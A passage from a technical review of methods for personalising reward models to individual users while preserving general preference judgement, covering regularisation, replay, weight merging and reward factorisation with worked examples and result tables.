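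But the smaller judge had not learned about individual users. Its score on the personal test rose from 53.7% through training on general rankings of answers. A higher score on Ma's benchmark can therefore come from better general judgement. Similarly, a model can score lower on RewardBench because it faithfully follows a personal preference. RewardBench may also fail to detect some loss of general ability because many of its comparisons are fairly easy. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), one judge averaged 79.4% on RewardBench but 60.8% on RewardBench 2, although the newer test is also harder to pass by guessing.

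Neither benchmark study gave the same personalised models both kinds of test. Ma and colleagues did not report RewardBench scores for their fine-tuned models, so their results don't show what general preference ability those models may have lost. A fuller test would score each model on the user's own preference pairs and on general pairs, before and after personalisation. It would also report each user's results separately. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), results varied about six times as much between users with different feedback habits as between work and everyday tasks.

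A person's own judgement of a personalised answer is hard to replace. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the scores from reward models had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers, similar to those from strong language models used as judges. Trained annotators also agreed only moderately with one another about how well an answer suited somebody else.

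## Holding a reward model close to what it already knows

Developers can add a term to the training loss that discourages a reward model from losing what it already knew. Yang, Ding and colleagues added a loss that preserves the model's ability to write text (*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, 2024). Le, Cao and colleagues penalised changes in how the model represents each response internally (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026). Both teams tested transfer to new data by training on one general preference dataset and testing on others. Neither fitted a reward model to an individual user, so their results are only indirect evidence about personalisation.

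### How fine-tuning distorts features

The scoring head of a reward model works on features, also called hidden states, which are the numbers that the rest of the network computes from a prompt and a response. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved for a simple two-layer network that training good features together with a new head can make the model worse on unfamiliar data.

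A small example with invented numbers shows how training a pretrained feature along with a new head can make a model wrong on inputs unlike its training examples. Suppose the right output is the sum of two inputs, x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained feature already equals that sum. A new head multiplies the feature by v, which starts at 0.2 and should become 1. In all the training examples, x₂ happens to be 0. If only the head trains, v rises to 1 and the model is right for every input. If the feature trains too, in very small steps, it becomes 1.26x₁ + x₂ and v stops at 0.79. The model still fits the training examples, since 1.26 × 0.79 is about 1, but it now multiplies x₂ by 0.79 instead of 1. Because x₂ was always 0, training changed only the feature's weight on x₁, and the head adjusted to that change.

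Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in ten image-recognition experiments. Training only the head gave an average accuracy of 83% on familiar images and 66% on unfamiliar ones, while full fine-tuning gave 85% and 59%. Training the head first and then the whole network beat full fine-tuning by 1 percentage point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones. Full fine-tuning worked better when the pretrained features were poor or the new images closely resembled the old.

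A reward model already has a trained head when the personal stage begins, so the cause of the problem in this example is absent. But the model can still lose good features, as happened in Puri and Prakash's politeness experiment.

### Keeping the ability to write

Yang and colleagues kept the next-word layer, or language-model head, alongside the new scoring head instead of replacing it. Both heads used the same hidden states, and the model trained on a combined loss:

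loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss

The reward loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. By default α was 0.01. The team called the result the Generalizable Reward Model and tried three text-generation losses:

- The DPO loss measures changes in the responses' probabilities against a frozen copy of the original language model.
- A version without the frozen copy needs less memory.
- An imitation loss uses only the chosen response: −log σ(β log π(y+ | x)), where π(y+ | x) is the probability that the language-model head gives to that response and β is 0.1.

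The σ in the imitation loss matters little. For any response, the gradient is between β/2 and β times that of the plain imitation loss, −log π(y+ | x). With α at 0.01, the term therefore acts like the plain loss with a weight of at most 0.001. Yang and colleagues also tried the plain loss with a weight of 0.001, and it worked about as well.

These losses come from a hypothetical adversarial problem. The reward model is optimised to rank the training pairs correctly, while an opposing policy is optimised to collect as much reward as possible without moving far from a reference model. The best such policy has a known formula, which also underlies DPO. Substituting that formula reduces the problem to a single loss with a ranking term, a DPO term and an imitation term. The derivation doesn't fully justify the final method, because the method replaces the ideal policy with the language-model head,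 which no longer has to match the reward.

The team trained reward models on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and tested them on two other datasets. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains people's choices between chatbot answers. The table shows percentage accuracy for Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, trained with the imitation version of the text-generation loss.

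| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen features | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| | Ordinary training | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| | Text-generation loss added | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen features | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| | Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| | Text-generation loss added | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen features | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
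| | Ordinary training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| | Text-generation loss added | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The gains were largest on HHH-Alignment, at 8.4 points with 40,000 pairs and 6.4 with 400,000. A model trained on 40,000 pairs with the extra loss did better on both unfamiliar tests than one trained on 400,000 pairs without it. All these models used low-rank adaptation, so the gains were in addition to any protection that method provides.

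Freezing the features gave the lowest accuracy on Unified-Feedback at every size, because a scoring head alone could not learn the task well. But with 8,000 pairs, it beat ordinary training on HHH-Alignment by 3.7 points and nearly matched it on MT-Bench. Fine-tuning the whole model is therefore riskier with little data, and one person would supply far fewer than 8,000 pairs.

The choice of text-generation loss hardly mattered with 400,000 pairs. With 40,000, the imitation loss reached 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 76.6% for DPO without the frozen copy and 71.6% for the full DPO loss. Too strong a penalty also hurt performance on unfamiliar data, where an α of 0.1 did worse than smaller values.

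Results on RewardBench were less consistent. With 40,000 pairs, the average score of a model based on Mistral 7B rose from 68.2 to 78.4. The Gemma model's average rose from 64.5 to 66.8, but its reasoning score fell from 64.8 to 61.5. Replacing its two-layer scoring head with a single layer raised the reasoning score to 77.0, so the effect depends a good deal on the rest of the design.

The extra loss also made the models better at choosing answers. In best-of-n selection with Mistral, a separate reward model standing in for human judgement scored the selected answers about 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training. The advantage remained when Yang and colleagues reversed a random 25% of the training labels. One person's choices also contain inconsistencies, though these are unlikely to be random.

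These results are not directly comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues, which seem much worse. They found that an imitation loss at the personal stage gave almost no lasting protection. Yang's models started with no general preference training to forget, and the tests measured how well they generalised from new training. A loss that helps a model learn transferable judgement in the general stage may do little to preserve it in the personal stage.

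*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), a newer design for judging edited images, also trains a language head and a scoring head together. Its language head is trained on 200,000 critiques from GPT-5 to explain the score, instead of imitating a preferred response. This gives the shared features a task closer to judging, but it requires written critiques.

### Penalising movement in the hidden states

Le and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original language model and compared its hidden states with those of the reward model during training. Their method, ANCHOR, adds the difference to the loss:

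loss = preference loss + λ × [D(x, y₁) + D(x, y₂)]

D(x, y) = (1 / Td) × Σₜ ‖hₜ − hₜ′‖²

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, T is the number of tokens in a response, and d is the number of values in each hidden state. For token t, hₜ is the hidden state in the model being trained and hₜ′ is the hidden state in the frozen copy. The sum covers only the response tokens. By default, the method uses hidden states from the last layer before the scoring head.

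The team set λ to 10⁻⁴, so the penalty is mild. If every value in every hidden state moved by 10, D would be 100 for each response and the penalty would be 0.02, compared with a preference loss of 0.69 for a model that gives both responses equal scores. The weakest of the three strengths that Le and colleagues tried worked best, so an even weaker one might have done better.

The team tested ANCHOR in a weak-to-strong setting, which researchers use to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the teacher, learns from correct preference labels and then labels new pairs of responses with probabilities. A larger model, the student, learns only from the teacher's labels. One teacher and student were Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, and the other two were Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion. The team trained each pair of models on one of three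 helpfulness datasets or one of three harmlessness datasets, then tested it on all three datasets of that kind.

Three measures compare the student with its teacher:

- Raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the dataset used for training.
- Out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another dataset.
- The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy by which the student falls short of the teacher on the training dataset.

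The net score shows when a student improves on other data by sacrificing performance on the data it was trained on. A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 with SEAM, a rival method, beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data but scored 15.67 points lower than its teacher on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.72.

ANCHOR won or tied for first place in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. That count somewhat overstates its advantage. No ANCHOR student fell below its teacher on the training dataset, so each win on out-of-distribution gain also counted as a win on the net score. By accuracy alone, ANCHOR came first in 11 of the 24 transfer tests, with ties counted as fractions. On a new dataset, its students were on average 5.45 points less accurate than a large model trained on correct labels from that dataset. Students trained without any extra method were 6.37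 points less accurate, so ANCHOR's average benefit was about 0.9 points.

Most of the remaining gap would exist even if the teacher made no mistakes. A large model trained on correct labels from the original dataset was still 5.22 points less accurate on average. ANCHOR removed most of the additional loss from imperfect labels, but this benefit might not carry over to personalisation, where the labels are a user's own choices rather than a small model's guesses.

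Transfer sometimes stayed negative with ANCHOR. A Qwen student trained with it on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, 2.61 points below its teacher. Changing λ or the layer did not fix this, and even a large model trained on HelpSteer3's correct labels reached only 58.4%. Preserving old features cannot make one group's preferences predict another's, and the preferred responses in these two datasets are of different kinds. They average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data.

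Le and colleagues also compared ANCHOR with simpler ways of limiting change. The table shows the gain over the teacher in percentage points for Llama students trained on HelpSteer3.

| Constraint | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Stopping early | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Low-rank adaptation at rank 8 instead of 16 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
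| Keeping three quarters of the weight change | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR, middle layers | 2.14 | 4.42 | 8.22 |
| ANCHOR, last layer | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every constraint improved transfer to both new datasets, which supports the general idea of constraining the model. The evidence that penalising hidden states works better than penalising weights comes mainly from the Anthropic result. The team also chose λ in this setting, although they used only HelpSteer3 data to do so.

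Running the frozen copy added about 14% to training time in one representative run. Developers can discard the copy after training, so using the finished reward model takes no extra compute.

### Preserving an ability or a position

The text-generation loss allows the hidden states to change as long as the language-model head can still predict the response from them. ANCHOR penalises all movement of the hidden states equally, including changes that do no harm. If training rotated all the hidden states and adjusted both heads to match, the predictions and the text-generation loss would stay the same, but the ANCHOR penalty could be large.

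Neither penalty directly protects the ranking of responses. A model can remain good at writing while it becomes worse at telling safe advice from dangerous advice. With ANCHOR, a small movement could still reverse a ranking if it is in a direction that the scoring head weights heavily. Both penalties also use only training texts, so neither would measure a change in how the model represents answers on other subjects.

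Le and colleagues used the original language model as the frozen copy, which had not yet learned to score responses. For personalisation, a developer could instead freeze the general reward model just before personalising it, so that the penalty would preserve features shaped by general preferences. This seems to suit the problem better, but it would also limit how far the model could adapt to a user who really disagrees with the majority.

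### Replaying general preference pairs

Replay protects rankings more directly by mixing general preference pairs into the personal training. The three-weight reward model from the drawer-closing section had weights of 2, 2 and 0 for accuracy, safety and humour, and one training step on a user's choice of a funnier but less accurate answer reversed its ranking of a general pair.

Suppose each step now uses both pairs. After the first step, the weights are about (1.24, 2, 1.64), and the model still ranks the general pair incorrectly, with a margin of −0.40. The general pair had little influence on that step because the model had ranked it correctly and confidently beforehand. Now that the model ranks it incorrectly, the pair has much more influence on the second step. That step brings the weights to (1.72, 2, 1.27), and the model then ranks both pairs correctly, with margins of 0.45 for the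 general pair and 0.82 for the user's.

The safety weight has no such protection, because the two answers in the general pair are equally safe. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a similar limitation in language models. Its method adds replay when the model's loss on earlier data rises above its original level, so it can respond only to forgetting that shows up in those data. A developer who wants to preserve safety judgements therefore has to include pairs whose answers differ in safety.

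The judgements most at risk depend on the data. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained language models with DPO on one kind of preference after another, without replay. When the models were trained on harmlessness and then helpfulness, the average margin on harmlessness pairs fell by 23.6%, from 0.925 to 0.707. The pattern was different when the two preferences were verbosity and coherence. Testing a personalised reward model on several kinds of general pair would show which kinds need more replay.

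Replay requires the old data or a good substitute. General preference data is often easy to get because several large datasets are public, but privacy rules can make other data unavailable. Language-model researchers have found two substitutes. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) replaces the pretraining data with similar text from the open web. *InstructReplay* (2026) has the original model answer general prompts before training. The adapted model then learns to match a frozen copy's next-word probabilities on those answers, and every update uses equal numbers of new and replayed examples.

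*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that matching probabilities in this way reduced forgetting slightly more than ordinary next-word training on the same replay text, and that text written by the model itself also worked. A reward model could do something similar by learning to reproduce the scores that a frozen copy of the general model gives to pairs of responses. This would require prompts and responses, but no human labels. Zhao and colleagues used a related method, matching the score gaps of specialist reward models.

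Adding one replayed example for every new one doubles the computation needed for training, which is still a small amount when a user has supplied 200 choices. If the total number of examples is fixed, replay leaves fewer for the new task. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) used 59 of 256 examples for replay. Replaying examples that the model had generated for a range of tasks caused less forgetting on held-out tasks than random replay did (3.5% compared with 5.0%), but it also produced a smaller gain on the new task (0.49 points compared with 0.98).

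Replay can also help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), mixing general text into fine-tuning made the target data 1.87 times as effective for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code, which was deliberately excluded from the general text.

Several teams replay preference pairs when they train language models. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) mixes the original preference pairs with new ones that the model generates and labels in later rounds. *Thomson* (2026) includes a DPO stage with "rehearsal" pairs in mathematics, safety, science and other subjects, which are meant to restore abilities that earlier training had weakened. The evidence for replay is less encouraging with adapted rewards. In the robot experiments of Marta and colleagues, co-training usually preserved the original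 task less well than low-rank adaptation did.

A related approach, orthogonal gradient descent, removes the part of each update that would change the model's output on old examples. In the three-weight model, the first step would then give weights of (2.44, 2, 0.44). The general pair keeps its margin of 2, but the user's preferred answer is still 1.56 behind, so the model learns the new preference more slowly. *HPSv3++* (2026) applies this method to an image reward model that had to learn to judge images from newer generators without losing its earlier judgement. The new preferences came from a broad dataset, not one person.

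### Merging weights

Merging combines models after training by averaging their weights. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, used it to give a general reward model more knowledge of mathematics and programming:

merged weights = λ × specialist language model + (1 − λ) × reward model

The merged model keeps the reward model's scoring head, which the specialist lacks. Both models must have the same architecture, and in these experiments both came from the same pretrained model. Lin and colleagues set λ to 0.35 in their main tests and recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5. Performance declined at high values.

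Merging a LLaMA-2 7B reward model with MAmmoTH, a language model trained on mathematics, raised its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics questions from 68.2% to 85.2% and on code from 78.9% to 84.1%. Accuracy on the harder chat questions fell from 47.6% to 44.7%. The safety score changed little, from 44.6% to 43.8%, but this is weak evidence that merging preserved existing ability, because the original model already scored worse than guessing.

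Choosing λ takes a small set of labelled pairs, which a developer could use for fine-tuning instead. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model on a small set of mathematics pairs, it reached 90.2% on those pairs but only 68.7% on RewardBench's mathematics questions. Its other RewardBench scores hardly changed, so fine-tuning caused little forgetting in this case, but little of what the model learned carried over to questions outside the training set.

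*DogeRM* adds knowledge to a reward model. A similar way to add a personal preference would be to average a personalised reward model with the general one it came from. The ANCHOR experiments included something very close to this, keeping only part of the weight change from training. Keeping three quarters of the change improved transfer for Llama trained on HelpSteer3, but keeping less made the model much worse on both old and new datasets. Averaging two models' weights doesn't exactly average their judgements, so a model halfway between two good ones may not be a good compromise.

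Newer work merges several models or parts of models. *UMM-RM* (2025) trains a reward model with several specialist parts and one shared part, then merges them into an ordinary network. The shared part contributes a fixed amount, to preserve common preferences, and a set of preference pairs determines how much each specialist contributes. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merges value models, which help steer a language model as it generates text. For trade-offs such as helpfulness against humour, a single merged model worked about as well as combining the predictions of separate ones, and needed less computation.

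### Tests on individual users

Most experiments with individual users have tried merging, and they have used language models instead of reward models. *MTA* (2025) combines the low-rank additions of the existing users most similar to a new one, then trains the result further on the new user's data. *Personalized Language Models via Privacy-Preserving Evolutionary Model Merging* (2025) searches for the best mixture of other users' additions. Both methods give a new user a better starting point, but they are designed mainly to fit that user more closely, not to preserve general judgement.

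In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate language model for each of 16 to 29 qualities, then used a person's choices to estimate how much they cared about each quality and mixed the models accordingly. Without any choices, the method gives every model equal weight. After 100 choices per simulated user, a judge playing that user preferred the personalised mixture to the equal one in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. In a small test, people also preferred the models fitted to their own choices. These percentages measure fit to the user, so the mixture could have lost accuracy in ways the judge did not notice or mind.

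*Using Context Is Not Enough* fine-tuned reward models on individual users' choices as a comparison for its own method. It used the Bradley–Terry loss alone for three steps, with no replay and no penalty for moving away from the original model, and restored the original weights before each new test pair. Restoring the weights stops damage from building up, but nothing protects the model's general judgement while the personal weights are in use.

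## Giving each user a few weights over shared reward functions

Reward factorisation gives each user their own weights over shared reward functions, which limits what a user's choices can change. Developers train the functions on many users, then keep them fixed, so a new user's choices adjust only the weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends the same division, with far more shared parameters than personal ones, so that the model adapts quickly.

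Suppose the shared reward functions measure accuracy, brevity and humour. Ana's weights are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and Ben's are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The table gives invented scores for three answers to the same question.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Humour | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Short and mostly accurate | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
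| Funny but wrong | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Ana prefers the long answer and Ben the short one, but both rank the wrong answer last.

### Learning the functions and questioning a new user

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF, which learns the reward functions from data, so developers don't have to decide in advance which qualities matter. The data form a grid with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and each cell records which response the user chose. PReF looks for user weights and function scores that together predict these choices.

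The user weights and function scores are both unknown at first, and learning them together from random starting values gave unstable results. PReF therefore starts with singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the few patterns behind most of the variation in a grid. It then trains a network to produce the function scores from the text, using the Bradley–Terry loss and a penalty on large user weights.

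This approach needs many people to judge the same pairs, which few datasets provide. In PRISM, the dataset of live conversations, each participant judged different responses, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models simulate the missing judgements, 50 for each prompt. They also created a dataset of 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as preferring short answers.

For a new user, PReF picks the questions whose answers would be most informative. It measures its uncertainty about a pair as:

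uncertainty = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = βI + Σₛ pₛ(1 − pₛ) dₛdₛᵀ

Here d lists the differences between the two responses' function scores. The sum covers the pairs the user has already judged, pₛ is the model's predicted probability for pair s, and β sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Suppose β is 1 and a user has judged two pairs that differ only in brevity, by 2, each with a predicted probability of 0.5. H is then 3 for brevity and 1 for humour. Another such pair has an uncertainty of 2/√3, or 1.15, while a pair that differs only in humour, by 2, has an uncertainty of 2. PReF would therefore show the user the humour pair next. It can also generate two responses that differ as much as possible in the most uncertain direction.

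PReF predicted preferences as well with 15 questions chosen this way as with more than 40 random ones. In the PRISM experiment, simulated users preferred PReF's responses to unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. Responses that followed the participants' own written instructions won 61.9% of the time.

The team also recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned from each volunteer's first 15 choices. In the other 15 pairs, the volunteers preferred its personalised version of a GPT-4o answer to the original 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). This is a good result for functions learned entirely from simulated users, but the team did not check whether the preferred answers were as accurate or as safe as the originals.

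More functions can describe more kinds of preference, but each one adds a weight to estimate. With 40 answers per user, PReF gained little from having more than six functions.

Badly estimated personal weights can make predictions less accurate than using no personal weights at all. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* tested PReF on simulated users with very diverse tastes. PReF was right 94.4% of the time for users in the training data but 81.1% for new users, who supplied nine pairs each. A shared model with no personal weights scored 90.5% for the new users. PReF might have done better if its own method had selected the nine pairs, which instead came from the dataset.

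### Learning a good starting point

Meta Reward Modeling, the method of Cai and colleagues, trains the shared part of the model specifically for adaptation to a few choices. It divides each training user's pairs into a small support set (10%) and a larger query set (90%), then repeats these steps:

1. The inner loop gives the user a shared set of starting weights, w₀, and takes one training step on the support pairs. Only the user's weights change.
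2. The model calculates the Bradley–Terry loss of the adapted weights on the query pairs.
3. The outer loop changes w₀ and the shared functions to reduce that loss.

The query loss depends on w₀ through the step in the inner loop. Training therefore favours starting weights from which a single step on a few pairs leads to good predictions on the others. Adapting the model to a new user requires only the inner loop.

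If the outer loop minimised the average loss over users, the shared functions could fit people with unusual tastes poorly. The method's robust objective therefore multiplies each user's query loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is the median loss among the users in the batch and γ is 0.5. If τ is 0.6, a user with a loss of 0.9 gets a multiplier of 0.65 and a user with a loss of 0.3 gets 0.35, so the user with the higher loss has more influence on the shared functions.

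Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,287 PRISM users, who had about six conversations each, and on 40 annotators of Reddit summaries. They trained on half the users and treated the other half as new users. All the methods in the table below start from features that a Skywork reward model computes. The figures are percentage accuracy for new users, averaged over 20 random splits.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 pairs per training user | Reddit, 150 pairs per training user |
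|---|---|---|---|
| Original Skywork reward model | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Shared Bradley–Terry model | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| LoRe, an earlier factorised model | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer Skywork features | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

Most of the improvement over the original reward model came simply from training on the dataset. With the same features, Meta Reward Modeling beat the shared model by only 0.7 to 1.3 points. Cai and colleagues emphasise a gain of about 1.5%, but they compare a version of their method that uses newer features with competing methods that mostly used the older ones.

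Removing parts of the method one at a time lowered accuracy for new users on PRISM, which was 64.9% with the full method. Accuracy fell to 63.1% when the model learned each user's weights separately, without the two loops. It fell to 63.8% when a single network replaced the combination of functions, and to 64.5% without the robust objective.

The robust objective raised average accuracy from 37.2% to 37.9% for the tenth of new users with the lowest accuracy. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because each person has only a few test conversations, so some are bound to score that low by chance. Focusing the objective on a smaller share of the hardest users made the overall results worse.

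Two shared functions were enough, and adding more made no noticeable difference. Multiplying both of a user's weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the responses are ranked, so with two functions each user's ranking depends on a single number. This limits how badly a few odd choices can distort the model, but it also allows very little variation between users.

### How much the personal weights add

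*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* raises a more basic doubt about whether such weights capture anything personal in real data. The method separates a shared set of weights from each user's departure from it, so researchers can set the departures to zero and see what they contributed. For 200 people from Community Alignment, a preference dataset covering five countries, this changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The median person had supplied 225 pairs, so a shortage of data is not an obvious explanation.

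Adapting the weights to new users lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with five pairs and 0.5 points with 50. The shared weights alone were 2.9 points more accurate for these users than the original reward model.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, with two groups of users wanting opposite things, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The real preferences may therefore be weaker, or the reward model's features may not represent them well. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy for new users did rise as those users supplied more examples, so the results may also depend on how a method learns the weights.

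A bug in LoRe's public code made factorisation look far more successful than it was. The code printed each rejected response with the brackets and quotation marks of a programming list but the chosen one as ordinary text, so a model could pick the right answer by avoiding brackets. Fixing the bug reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model's.

### Allowing for uncertainty about a user

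PReF and Meta Reward Modeling both treat a user's estimated weights as exact when they score a response, even though three comparisons give much less information about a person than thirty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* introduces VRF, which instead represents a user as a bell-shaped probability distribution. Its centre represents what the person seems to want, and its width represents how uncertain this is. An encoder network produces a distribution from each of the user's comparisons. VRF multiplies these together, which gives clearer comparisons more influence and narrows the result as comparisons are added.

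Each shared function has its own distribution, called a probabilistic preference base. The function gets more weight the closer this distribution is to the user's, in both centre and width. The weights are always positive and add up to 1.

VRF also makes less confident predictions when the functions disagree about a pair:

P(chosen over rejected) = σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

Here m is the weighted average of the differences in function scores, and s² is their weighted variance. In the example above, the short answer scores 1 lower than the long one in accuracy, 3 higher in brevity and the same in humour. With Ben's weights, m is 0.7 and s² is 3.61. The ordinary formula gives a probability of 0.67 that Ben prefers the short answer, and VRF's gives 0.61. During training, pairs with a large variance also change the model less.

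For new users with very diverse simulated tastes, VRF was 95.1% accurate, compared with 90.5% for a shared model. On PRISM, its average accuracy across familiar and new users was 61.8%, compared with 60.1%. Its predicted probabilities on PRISM were also closer to the actual frequencies, with the average gap falling from 0.084 to 0.027.

The loss includes a term that keeps the shared reward functions (the preference bases) distinct, and removing that term lowered accuracy on the simulated users by 3.6 points.

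### Weights that change with the prompt

The methods described so far give a person the same weights for every prompt. They can't directly represent someone whose preferences depend on the situation, such as the person at the film seminar. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, used a mixture of experts, in which a small network called a router chooses the weights after reading the prompt:

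r(x, y) = Σₖ πₖ(x) rₖ(x, y)

The experts, r₁ to r_K, are scoring heads on a frozen reward model, and the router's weights are positive and sum to 1. Ordinary training produced experts that behaved much alike, so the team added three terms to the loss. These encourage the router to use few experts for each prompt but all of them across the dataset, and encourage the experts' judgements to be uncorrelated. The result is called a sparse mixture.

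After training on 36,000 general preference pairs, many of the 20 experts had recognisable specialities. The prompts that the router sent mainly to one expert were competition mathematics problems, and on these that expert was 32 points more accurate than the average expert.

To personalise the model, Wang and colleagues froze the experts and trained only the router. They used a dataset in which the better response depends on the quality someone asks for, such as humour or scientific rigour. Training on five examples per quality raised average accuracy by about 14 points, and training on 50 raised it from 46.3% to 72.1%. An ordinary mixture with the same router and training procedure improved only from 43.9% to 53.5%, so the specialised experts accounted for most of the gain.

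The benefit was smaller for five simulated individuals. The sparse mixture improved by 2.5 points to 94.1%, while an ordinary mixture lost 0.7 points. An ensemble that used the same weights for every prompt to combine reward models reached 93.7%.

Specialisation slightly lowered general preference accuracy, from 84.8% for the ordinary mixture to 83.8% for the sparse one. But Wang and colleagues measured this before adapting the router. Adaptation could send a mathematics problem to the wrong expert, which would do more damage when the experts are more specialised. Safety faces the same risk, since several experts handle mostly harmful requests.

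To check response quality after adaptation, Wang and colleagues trained policies with reward models adapted to creativity and to scientific rigour, then compared each with a policy trained on the unadapted reward. In both comparisons, a language model judged the personalised policy's responses better in overall quality in 52.5% of cases and the other policy's better in about 45%. This is mildly reassuring, but the test used only 200 prompts from the dataset that had supplied the personal examples. The researchers also warn that adaptation could bypass safety constraints.

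### What a small set of weights can and cannot protect

Because the reward functions stay fixed, one person's choices cannot affect anyone else's reward, and developers can undo the personalisation by restoring the shared weights. But the studies provide almost no direct evidence that the reward model keeps its general preference ability while the personal weights are in use.

| Method | Shared functions | Personal weights | Test of general judgement after fitting a user |
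|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | About 6 | Positive or negative | None |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 2 | Positive or negative | None |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | 1 to 20 | Positive or negative | None |
| VRF | 8 or 12 | Positive, adding up to 1 | None |
| Sparse mixture | 20 | Positive, adding up to 1, different for each prompt | Quality of responses for two preferences |

The model can still misjudge answers when the shared functions are intact. Suppose a third user, Carla, chooses several jokes, and the model gives her weights of 0.1 for accuracy, 0.3 for brevity and 0.6 for humour. The funny but wrong answer now scores 2.4, the short one 1.1 and the long one 0.3. The accuracy function still gives the wrong answer a low score, but its weight is too small to change the ranking. The three-weight model in the drawer-closing section was also a factorised reward, and it failed in the same way.

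Negative weights can do more harm. A person who dislikes jokes needs a negative weight for humour, but a negative weight for accuracy makes the model reward errors. If there is only one shared function, a negative weight reverses every judgement. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, this happened in 13 of 1,000 fits to individual users.

Requiring positive weights rules out that reversal but limits the preferences the model can represent. In an experiment with simulated users who had opposite tastes, a model with one reward function was 89% accurate when it allowed negative weights and 51% accurate when it did not. Adding a second function removed the difference, because it could score responses in the opposite way to the first.

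Unlike signed weights, positive weights also guarantee that when every shared function ranks a general pair correctly, the weighted sum of those functions does too, for every user. Developers could therefore test the functions once on a large set of general pairs and count the pairs that all of them rank correctly. None of these papers reports such a count. It may be low for the sparse mixture, because its training discourages the experts from agreeing. A safer design would make each function a complete reward that favours a different style, so that all of them penalise dangerous advice.

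Developers can't easily protect a single quality, such as safety, by fixing its weight, because the learned functions don't have to match qualities that people would name. Mixing the functions together and adjusting every user's weights to compensate leaves all the rewards unchanged, so a function that seems to measure safety in one version of the model may be spread over several functions in another.

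A given set of functions cannot express every preference. Suppose Ana also likes worked examples, and two answers have the same scores for accuracy, brevity and humour but only one contains an example. Whatever her weights, the model gives both answers the same reward. If answers with examples are usually longer, her choices may instead produce a negative weight on brevity, which would raise the reward for long answers on every subject. Adding a function for examples would fix this, but each new function requires more choices from every user and adds another weight that odd choices can affect.

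The shared functions can also be too narrow before any user's weights are fitted. In the same study, shared weights learned from PRISM predicted PRISM choices with 63.3% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for the original reward model. On Community Alignment, their accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 63.6% for the original. The underlying network was frozen, so learning a new way to combine its features was enough to reduce accuracy on another group of people.

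## Reading a user's past choices at the time of scoring

A factorised reward model stores a few weights for each user. Another approach stores only the user's past choices, which the reward model reads whenever it scores an answer for that user. Reading them does not change the shared weights, so an answer scored without the history gets the same score as before. Getting the model to use the choices correctly is difficult. Developers usually do this by training the shared weights on personal preferences, which can itself cause forgetting.

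### Past choices in the prompt

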